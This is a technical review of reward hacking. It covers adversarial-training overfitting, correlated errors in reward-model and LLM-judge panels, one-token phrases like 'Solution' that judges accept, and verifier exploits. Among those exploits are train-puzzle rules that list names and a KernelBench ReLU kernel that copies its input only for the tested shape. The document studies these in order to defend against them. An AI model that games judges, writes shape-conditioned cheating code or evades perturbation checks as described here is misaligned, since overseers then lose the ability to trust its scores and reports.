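Attacks copied from other networks also showed that adversarial training had partly disabled the test instead of making the network able to withstand it. Tramèr and colleagues computed single-step changes on a different, ordinary network and applied them to the adversarially trained one. Its error rate was 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for changes computed on the network itself. Changes computed on the adversarially trained network were also less damaging to other networks. On one of these they caused 31.1% errors, compared with 39.2% when the changes came from an ordinary network of the same design as the adversarially trained one.

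Tramèr and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the random move to training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This again produced a network that passed the new test without being robust. It labelled more than 90% of the images correctly under that test, but only 18.0% under a 20-step attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

This failure can happen suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter named it "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They made single-step training work by starting each attack from a random point, but with other settings, such as too large a step, accuracy against a multi-step attack could fall to 0%, even on the training images.

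*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one such run on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy against the multi-step attack collapsed while accuracy against the single-step attack jumped. The jump occurred on test images as well as training images, because the network had adapted to the type of attack and not to particular pictures. Revealing the problem therefore required a different attack rather than new pictures.

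*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko, 2020) found that a random starting point helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller, and that it doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting. This failure occurred even in a network with a single layer of a few filters, so it doesn't require a huge network with many possible exploits.

Two remedies protect the test in different ways while keeping the low compute requirements of single-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter regularly measured accuracy against a multi-step attack on a small batch of training images and stopped training when that accuracy collapsed. Training didn't reward the network for passing this check, so the check remained informative. Andriushchenko added a term to the objective that penalizes changes in the gradient's direction within the permitted range of perturbations. This narrowed the gap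 with multi-step training but didn't close it.

Tramèr and colleagues instead computed some of the adversarial examples on fixed, pre-trained networks, so the network in training could not weaken these examples by altering its own gradient. They then tested it with attacks computed on different networks. For one large classifier, the error rate under the most damaging of these attacks was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with single-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the new method. Most of the benefit came from computing examples on a separate network, and using more networks added little.

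The protection covered only attacks transferred from other networks. Attacks that started with a random step and then used the network's own gradient did about as much damage as before. The network still won the first round of a 2017 competition among 70 submissions, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over all the attacks. In the final round, the winning defence scored well on average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. Another entry, which built on the network from Tramèr and colleagues, never fell below 53.6%. Ranking defences by their worst result instead of their average would have changed the winner, as it does when selecting exploits.

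### Multi-step training under later tests

The single-step results closely fit the strong form of the argument. Networks were selected using a test that took little compute, and the optimizer found networks that passed by making the test ineffective. The main evidence against the argument comes from multi-step training. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracies for networks with ordinary training and with multi-step adversarial training. The table compares these with the results of single-step training.

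| Training method and data | Accuracy against a single-step attack | Accuracy against a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, ImageNet | 73.4% | 35.2% |
| Single-step after a random move, MNIST | Over 90% | 18.0% |
| Multi-step, MNIST | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| Multi-step, CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 49.7% |

The stronger attack on ImageNet was a single step after a random move, and the others were multi-step attacks. The rows come from two papers that used different networks, so only the differences within a row are informative. The gap between the weak and strong tests is 2 to 7 points after multi-step training and 38 points or more after single-step training. In other tables by Yao and colleagues, the last figure is about 47%.

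Training against a multi-step attack still selects for models that pass a particular test, so a small gap on that attack could in principle hide a subtler exploit. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) provide stronger evidence because they chose their attacks after the defences existed. Several of the thirteen defences they tested combined a new component with adversarial training. In three of these, the combination did worse than multi-step adversarial training alone.

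One defence replaced a standard part of the network with a function designed to make gradients useless. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack that averaged over many nearby points reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. The defence probably failed for the same reason as single-step training. If gradients are useless, the attack that runs during training finds only weak examples, so the network never learns to resist strong ones.

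Another defence hid random parts of each image and reconstructed them. With adversarial training added, its accuracy fell to 32% under a better attack, while the same type of network with adversarial training alone kept more than 40%. A third defence used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. An attack with a better-chosen goal reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of a network with full multi-step training. More steps or restarts lowered it by only about one more point. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to hold because its design was simple and its evaluation was careful.

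Multi-step adversarial training thus served as the baseline against which the other defences failed. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) later called it one of the few defences to keep any advantage under this kind of testing, but described its performance as poor. Both judgements are fair, because an accuracy of 40% to 50% under attack is much better than the 4% of ordinary training but still lets the attacker succeed about half the time. Adversarial training also reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

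The robustness was also narrow. Under an attack that penalizes large changes but sets no fixed limit on them, the multi-step network of Yao and colleagues was only 19.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even proven robustness to one class of changes on MNIST doesn't extend to changes that nobody considered during training.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the invariance of the training examples matters. Their network classifies several crops of each picture and averages the answers. In one version, the attack during training had to find a single change that worked across all the crops. In another, it attacked each crop separately. On MNIST, accuracy against a multi-step attack was 95.7% with the shared changes and 93.4% with the separate ones, compared with 93.2% for standard adversarial training. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much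 they vary between runs. If they are real, training on brittle examples added almost nothing to the robustness gained from standard adversarial training, while training on invariant ones improved it.

### Features that small changes leave intact

A network that really resists small changes may still rely on the wrong features. An attack that can change each pixel only slightly can blur fine detail, but it can't replace a green meadow with a desert. Training against such attacks can therefore favor large, conspicuous features, whether or not they are relevant to the right answer.

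An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A classifier has to distinguish cows from camels using coat texture, a genuine feature, and background greenness, a misleading one. For cows, texture averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and greenness averages 3 with a standard deviation of 3. The averages for camels are the negatives of these. Texture separates the two animals better relative to its noise, but its values are smaller.

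Now let an attacker shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, the best weight for a feature with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\mu - \epsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

and falls to zero once $\epsilon$ reaches $\mu$. The attack therefore removes a larger share of texture's value than of greenness's. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for three sizes of shift, without an attack. In the last column, the classifier works in a new place where cows stand in front of sand and camels in front of grass.

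| Largest shift in training | Accuracy in the original place | Accuracy where backgrounds are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.9 | 93.5% | 34.0% |

The training achieves what its objective specifies, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 76.7% under attacks of size 0.9 in the original place. It does this by shifting weight to the background, which makes the classifier less accurate than random guessing when the backgrounds change.

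The same training helps when the large, noisy feature is genuine and the small, precise one is misleading. Accuracy in the new place then rises from 9.0% without adversarial training to 66.0% with shifts of 0.9. Adversarial training selects features by their size relative to the permitted change, regardless of whether they are genuine.

The example is a linear classifier with two features, so it shows only that the effect is possible. Some observations of real networks suggest that robust training does favour features that people can see. Tramèr and colleagues describe how maximizing an adversarially trained detector's score, with no limit on how much the input could change, produced recognizable images of the target class. But people can also see backgrounds, and a recognizable image of a cow could well include a meadow. Testing whether a network relies on the background would require changing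 the background while leaving the animal as it was.

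## Reward models and judges that share the same errors

Changing the evaluator is a perturbation too. Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Others use a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade answers. Both kinds of evaluator make mistakes. An exploit that depends on a mistake is invariant to a change of evaluator if all the other evaluators share that mistake, and brittle if they don't.

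### Shared and separate error

Suppose $J$ evaluators score the same answers on the same scale. An evaluator's error on an answer is its score minus the answer's true quality. Write the error of evaluator $j$ as

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

where $c$ is the same for all evaluators and $u_j$ belongs to evaluator $j$ alone. Both vary from answer to answer and average zero. Assume that they are independent of each other, and that $u_j$ has the same variance for every evaluator.

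The error of the average score is $c$ plus the average of the separate parts. Averaging leaves $c$ as it is, while the separate parts partly cancel, so

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement is different. If we subtract the average score from evaluator $j$'s score, the true quality and $c$ both drop out, leaving $u_j$ minus the average of the separate parts. The expected squared difference is

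$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

which doesn't contain $c$ at all.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect these formulas to selection. When an optimizer keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, it favours candidates whose errors happen to be large and positive. If the average score has error variance $v$, the selected candidate's score exceeds its true quality by at most

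$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

in expectation. The proof first shows that the largest of the $K$ errors has an expected value of at most $\ln K/\lambda + \lambda v/2$ for every positive $\lambda$, then chooses the $\lambda$ that makes this smallest.

The table uses invented values of 0.2 for $\text{Var}(c)$ and 0.8 for $\text{Var}(u)$.

| Evaluators | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement, best of 1,000 |
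|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The first four extra evaluators help a great deal, but the next fifteen help much less. With 1,000 candidates, the bound for five evaluators is the same as for one evaluator and 12 candidates. Even with unlimited evaluators, it is the same as for one evaluator and 4 candidates, so a panel of this kind never removes all the risk of an extensive search.

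If the two variances are swapped, five evaluators disagree much less (0.16 instead of 0.64), but they also offer much less protection, because the error variance of their average is 0.84 and the bound rises to 3.4.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Suppose all five judges on a panel score long summaries two points higher than short ones. Long summaries may really be two points better, or all five judges may overrate them by two points. Both explanations predict the same scores, and therefore the same disagreement between judges. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. They add to the true quality any quantity that varies between answers and averages zero, then subtract it from every judge's error. This changes the shared error without changing any score. To measure the shared error, a designer needs outside information, such as known correct answers, or further assumptions about the judges.

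A second, stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for known answers. If the designer treats its scores as the true quality, its random errors look exactly like errors that all the other judges share. Two measures from outside the panel fix this only if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's errors, which is hard to establish when both measures are language models.

The bound on overstatement requires more assumptions than the impossibility result. The judges' scores must be on a common scale. If a judge is too generous to all answers to one question, this doesn't change which answer wins, but it adds to the overstatement. Large errors must also be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. The candidates don't have to be independent. Even when the errors are normal and independent, the bound is somewhat loose, since the largest of 1,000 errors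 is about 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with the bound's 3.7.

The assumption about large errors is the hardest to defend when an optimizer learns from earlier scores, because the bound then requires the errors to stay as small as before no matter what the search has already found. An optimizer that finds an exploit and proposes more answers like it breaks this condition. The formula therefore suits a single round of best-of-many selection much better than reinforcement learning.

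### How much error real judges share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap between nine language models from seven developers when used as judges. The models labeled 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

The errors of two judges had an average correlation $\rho$ of 0.39, about twice the 0.2 in the invented example. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

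$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The result would stay below 2.6 no matter how many judges with the same correlation the designer added. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

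All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the error rates would probably be lower on easier material. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on three other tasks, including one where it was 89% accurate.

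Afrin and Shihab compared single judges with panels at picking the best of up to 32 answers that a small language model gave to each of 120 maths questions. A panel of five overstated the quality of its picks by 0.107 less than single judges did on the study's scale, and its share of correct picks was about 3 percentage points higher. Taking the panel's lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, selected no better than averaging the scores, within the margin of error. These rules lower an answer's score when only some judges overrate it, but don't correct the score when all of them do. The test had little room to show differences, because only 3% of the small model's answers were correct.

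### Groups of reward models

Kohli's judges graded only a fixed set of items. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) optimized language models against groups of reward models, using models that are small by current standards. They pretrained five copies of the same network on general text, each with a different random seed. They then trained each copy five times on human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

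The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and were more likely to overrate each other's picks.

The researchers then built panels of five reward models. In one test, a panel picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared the pick with an ordinary summary. The larger model preferred the pick in 90% of cases when the panel's members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the pick. Panels whose members had different pretraining also led to exploits least often in reinforcement learning.

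The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge. The panels again did better, but this comparison showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

They also identified five exploits that every member of the panel rewarded:

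- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long.
- These summaries also copied more from the post, and the longest sequence of characters they had in common with it doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which removed details that could be wrong.

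People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both. Lists, however, were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The researchers suggest that training moves answers far from the preference data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models then disagree little, so their disagreement gives the designer little warning where it is most needed.

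A longer experiment shows that a panel can improve the training signal without preventing eventual failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter language model on grade-school maths without telling it the correct answers. After each solution, an evaluator was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

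At first, with the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with the correct answers. But when the researchers continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with repetitions of the final answer and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

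Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, the model itself and three from other developers. This smoothed the reward curve, as the formula for the average predicts, because separate errors partly cancel. Accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. In the three-class model, this means that averaging removed brittle exploits and training then found invariant ones.

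Outside information helped much more. When the evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the training questions, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The model in training had no access to these answers, so it couldn't predict when an empty argument would fail.

The logarithm may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator without the correct answer gives an honest solution a 97% chance of being right and an exploit 99.9%. The exploit's reward is then about 0.03 higher. An evaluator with the answer might give the exploit only 0.1%, which lowers its reward by about 6.9. Even if this happens on only 1% of questions, the average loss is 0.07, more than twice the gain. A reward limited to 0 or 1 would give a much smaller penalty. Rentschler and Roberts tested the remedy only on this one maths task.

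### Answers without content

The simplest known exploits of language-model judges contain no answer. Lyu and colleagues planted some of them in their experiments on reachability, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first discovered the patterns by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with a judge that compared each response with a correct reference answer. The training collapsed, and the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text). Many were just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

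Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses on a range of judges. The ten included a blank space, a full stop, a colon, "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word for "solution" in several languages. They gave each judge questions from five collections, three of them mathematical, along with the correct answers. The table shows the share of empty responses that each judge accepted. The highest rate is for each judge's worst combination of response and collection. The first five judges were in wide use when the paper appeared.

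| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| The same, retrained on 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

This kind of exploit doesn't depend on the question, so a brittleness test that reworded the problem or changed its numbers wouldn't detect it. Changing the judge works better, but not reliably. On one collection of grade-school maths problems, the word "Solution" passed as an answer to 90.5% of questions when the large Qwen model was the judge, 82.2% with the large Llama model, 40.1% with GPT-4o, 29.3% with o1 and 5.9% with Claude 4.

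Asking the same judge several times wasn't a reliable defence either. The researchers had the two Qwen models reason step by step and took a majority vote of five verdicts from each. The large model's average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the small model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The test introduced the reasoning and the voting together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

Removing the question from the judge's instructions, so that it saw only the response and the reference answer, had a much larger effect on maths. The large Qwen model's error rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On a collection of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see the question to grade such material.

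The last two rows of the table describe retraining. Zhao and colleagues made the added examples by taking the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelling that sentence as wrong. None of these sentences was among the ten test responses, so the retrained judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. But most of the improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary graded responses that another group had collected, and the added sentences reduced the small error that remained.

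They measured the retrained judge only on fixed responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a harder test of a similar remedy. Retraining a judge on known exploits cut the average number of wrongly accepted responses during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses seen without it. A new search against the retrained judges still found tokens that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining made exploits rarer and harder to reach but did not eliminate them, which supports the weak form of the argument.

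### Random and systematic errors

When training uses a single evaluator, whether its errors repeat matters more than whether other evaluators share them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. They call it systematic if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

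Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, with random errors. A correct answer earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.2. This difference of 0.6 is a weaker training signal than the difference of 1 from a perfect verifier, but it still favours correct answers, and no wording can raise an incorrect answer's average above 0.2. If the verifier instead accepts every answer that contains a certain word, an incorrect answer with that word earns 1 every time. Repeated evaluation, like a brittleness test, filters out random errors but not systematic ones. If the errors are independent on each check, an incorrect answer passes three in a row only 0.8% of the time, while one that exploits a systematic error passes all three.

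Egashira and colleagues trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to an exact verifier. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. A systematic error that rejected correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting harm, and how much depended on what triggered the acceptance. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with an error-free verifier, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". A model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly, although it gets no extra reward for doing so. To include "python", the models began writing Python code and making up its output, which replaced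 the correct method.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors, but accuracy could collapse. A likely reason is that the middle of a symmetric range is still the right answer.

Occasional use of the error-free verifier was less effective here than in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. Using it on every tenth training step reduced a plateau to a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. This is possibly because the rewards were only 0 or 1, so the verifier couldn't impose a very large penalty. The model may also have relearned the exploit between the steps that used the verifier.

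Models can tolerate only so many random errors, too. In one of the experiments Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions. In another experiment, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points.

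In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error using a task where a program could calculate true quality exactly. A language model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action by citing which of ten features mattered. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the program could work out every minimal set of features that settled the decision. An explanation scored well if it cited the relevant features and few others.

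The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with verifiers that each had a different fault. True quality started at 0.731 in every run. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Features cited, start and end | True quality at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5.3 → 3.9 and 4.0 → 3.8 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 5.0 → 3.3 and 4.1 → 4.5 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
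| Language model identifies the cited features | 5.3 → 4.2 | 0.865 |
| Random error on 5% of features | 4.7 → 3.8 | 0.821 |
| Random error on 15% of features | 5.8 → 4.3 and 3.9 → 4.5 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random error on 30% of features | 5.1 → 4.5 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 6.2 → 4.6 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that relevant features are present | 6.1 → 7.4 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 6.0 → 7.5 and 5.1 → 8.6 | 0.667 and 0.639 |

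Training exploited the last two verifiers because neither penalizes an explanation for citing extra features. An explanation that cites almost every feature is certain to include the ones that matter. In the first run with the last verifier, the proxy score on new examples reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667.

Training still worked when the verifier was missing the rule, because the verifier still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. It also worked with the language-model judge, although that was a single run. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

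Random errors on 15% or 30% of features left true quality about as low as the exploited verifiers did. These results look worse than the earlier ones because an error rate of 15% on each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. The noisy verifiers showed the designer scores below the true quality, which at least gave a reason to investigate, while the exploited ones showed near-perfect scores.

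Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues estimated how often each verifier would prefer the worse of two explanations. For the same rate of wrong preferences, verifiers that tended to overrate explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to underrate them. The difference went in the same direction in a second implementation, which included another language model, but its size couldn't be established. The verifier that checked only whether the features settled the decision reduced true quality in all ten new runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. None of the possible causes the researchers tested accounted for the gap.

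## Automatic checks of reasoning and code

A verifier can also be an ordinary program that runs a model's answer and checks the result. The empty phrases that fooled the language-model judges don't work on such a program, but it accepts every answer that meets the conditions its author wrote. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models for maths, logic and programming, the verifier's output is the reward. As in any brittleness test, a perturbation helps only if it changes something an exploit relies on.

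### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) tested language models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains by attributes such as colour and length, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model must write a logical rule that explains the difference, for example "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks that it covers every eastbound train and no westbound one.

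A model can pass this check without finding any pattern. In one puzzle, GPT-5 mini listed the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5 sometimes wrote what looked more like a rule, in which a train goes east if it has any car from a list of named cars. Since each car belongs to only one train, this is still a list of trains, and it doesn't help predict which way a new train will go.

Helff and colleagues introduced isomorphic perturbation testing to detect these exploits. They apply the finished rule to a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same attributes. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but one that lists the old names no longer matches anything. An output counts as an exploit if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

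The researchers ran this test on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows the results for the hardest quarter and for all the puzzles.

| Model | Passed the renamed check, levels 16–20 | Exploits, levels 16–20 | Exploits, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
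| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion and 7 billion | 0–2% | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without training on verifiable rewards | 0–14% | 0 | 0 |

Across all models, Helff and colleagues count 40 exploits in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20, though their table gives one more in each range. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, produced almost three quarters of them. On the hardest puzzles, it produced about 25 exploits for every rule that passed both checks.

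The "effort" setting controls how much a model computes before it answers. Raising it from low to high led GPT-5 mini to produce 84 exploits, but also about 250 more rules that passed the renamed check. By this measure, the extra computation mostly produced better answers.

The comparison between models suggests a cause but doesn't establish it. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards produced no exploits. Olmo 3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

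A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded using the original check and the other using the renamed check. The maximum reward was 10. In the run rewarded on the original check, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the run rewarded on the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference is large.

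### A rule that survives renaming

The gap is the score on the original check minus the score on the renamed one, so only an exploit that fails the renamed check can widen it. The second run rewarded the model for passing the renamed check. We would therefore expect a gap near zero whether the model learned to find patterns or learned an exploit that still works after renaming.

To construct an example of such an exploit, suppose every train has one car, there are three colours, two lengths and three loads, and the true rule is that red trains go east.

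| Train | Colour | Length | Load | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Short | Coal | East |
| 2 | Red | Long | Grain | East |
| 3 | Red | Short | Timber | East |
| 4 | Blue | Short | Coal | West |
| 5 | Green | Long | Grain | West |
| 6 | Blue | Long | Timber | West |

A model could write that a train goes east if its car is red, short and loaded with coal, or red, long and loaded with grain, or red, short and loaded with timber. This rule still lists the eastbound trains, but it fully describes each one instead of naming it. It passes the original check, and it also passes the check with the names changed because it contains no names.

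The list fails on new trains, such as a long red one loaded with coal, which should go east but isn't listed. The list covers three of the six possible kinds of red train, and its coverage shrinks quickly as trains gain more cars. With three cars in a fixed order, 5,832 different trains are possible. Of these, 4,104 have a red car, and a list of ten descriptions would recognize ten of them.

A list of this kind can solve every puzzle that a genuine rule can solve. It would fail only if a westbound train had exactly the same description as an eastbound one, and then no rule based on attributes could separate the two.

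As the paper describes it, the renamed check would not block the list. The instructions ask for a "minimal" rule that captures the key pattern, but the check tests only whether the rule covers the right trains. The appendix's fuller description of the training runs mentions no limit on the rule's length and no test on new trains. The same problem affects the accuracy figures in the first table, because Helff and colleagues treat every rule that passes the renamed check as genuine.

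It is unclear whether a model would find this exploit. GPT-5 already lists cars by name, and it would only have to replace each name with a description copied from the puzzle. But the resulting rule would be long. Describing ten trains with three cars each and three attributes per car takes 90 conditions, while a list of names takes ten entries. A model that almost never writes such a rule would almost never be rewarded for it, and Lyu and colleagues found that exploits that start out that rare usually don't take hold. Helff and colleagues report no case of this exploit. The experiment shows that renaming removed the incentive to list names, as intended, but it can't show that the model learned to find patterns. Scoring the rules on trains left out of the puzzle would test that directly.

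### A ReLU kernel that did nothing

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. KernelBench is a widely used set of 250 problems in which a language model has to write a faster version of a calculation from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The evaluation runs both versions on random inputs, compares their outputs and measures their speed.

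Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found a perturbation in this evaluation that could not work. One of the problems is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others as they are:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

The evaluation drew its inputs at random between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves these numbers unchanged, so the correct output was always identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input without doing any calculation. The program passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times.

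New random seeds could not have exposed this exploit, because each test input contains about 1.6 billion numbers and no seed produces a negative one. Repeated testing can catch an exploit that fails in 1% of conditions, but this one does not fail in any condition that the evaluation could generate.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) describes a program he found among the examples that researchers had used to train a coding model. The program recognized the test's random seeds and looked up its answers in a prepared table. New seeds would probably work against this exploit because it depends on which numbers the test draws, while the ReLU exploit depends only on the range they come from.

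The ReLU program also checked the input's shape, which makes it harder to catch. It returned the input unchanged only when the shape matched the one used in the test, 4,096 rows by 393,216 columns, and ran a correct kernel for any other shape.

| Test input | Shape used in the test | Any other shape |
|---|---|---|
| New random numbers from 0 to 1 | Correct output, 374 times as fast | Correct output at ordinary speed |
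| The same numbers with a minus sign | Wrong output | Correct output at ordinary speed |

Changing the sign exposes the exploit only if the shape stays the same. If a tester changes both, the correct kernel runs and the output is right, so varying more things at the same time can make a test weaker. Changing only the shape also gives a correct output, but timing the program again would show that the speedup had disappeared. Gallego's held-out configurations, which measured speed, exposed programs of this type.

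Zhang and colleagues test each kernel on the original input numbers and on those numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They keep the shape of the inputs fixed because a good kernel is often written for one shape. For example, GPT-5.5 made another calculation 2.2 times as fast partly by fixing the length of a loop at 64, which let the compiler optimize it. A test with other shapes would have rejected this legitimate solution.

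For 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven language models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test and failed one of the new ones. Negated inputs caught the most failures. Some of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a formula for the variance that loses accuracy when the numbers are very large or very small. KernelBench had also compared the kernels with a version of PyTorch that left a standard hardware acceleration switched off, and correcting this changed the overall results more than the new tests did. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

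### Kernels that pass with every sign and scale

After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models read the code of each, and both flagged the same six as exploits. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the six and confirmed four. The true number may be higher, since only one model flagged another eight kernels with wrong algebra whose output happened to stay within the permitted error.

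The clearest of the four comes from a problem with a table of predictions $p$ and a list of targets $t$. The kernel has to average

$$\max(0,\; 1 - p \times t)$$

over the whole table, using the target that belongs to each prediction's column. The kernel by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, used the target that belongs to the row. In a table with two rows and two columns, this mistake is easy to see. Let the first column contain only ones and the second only zeros, with targets 1 and −1. The correct average is 0.5, and the kernel's answer is 1.

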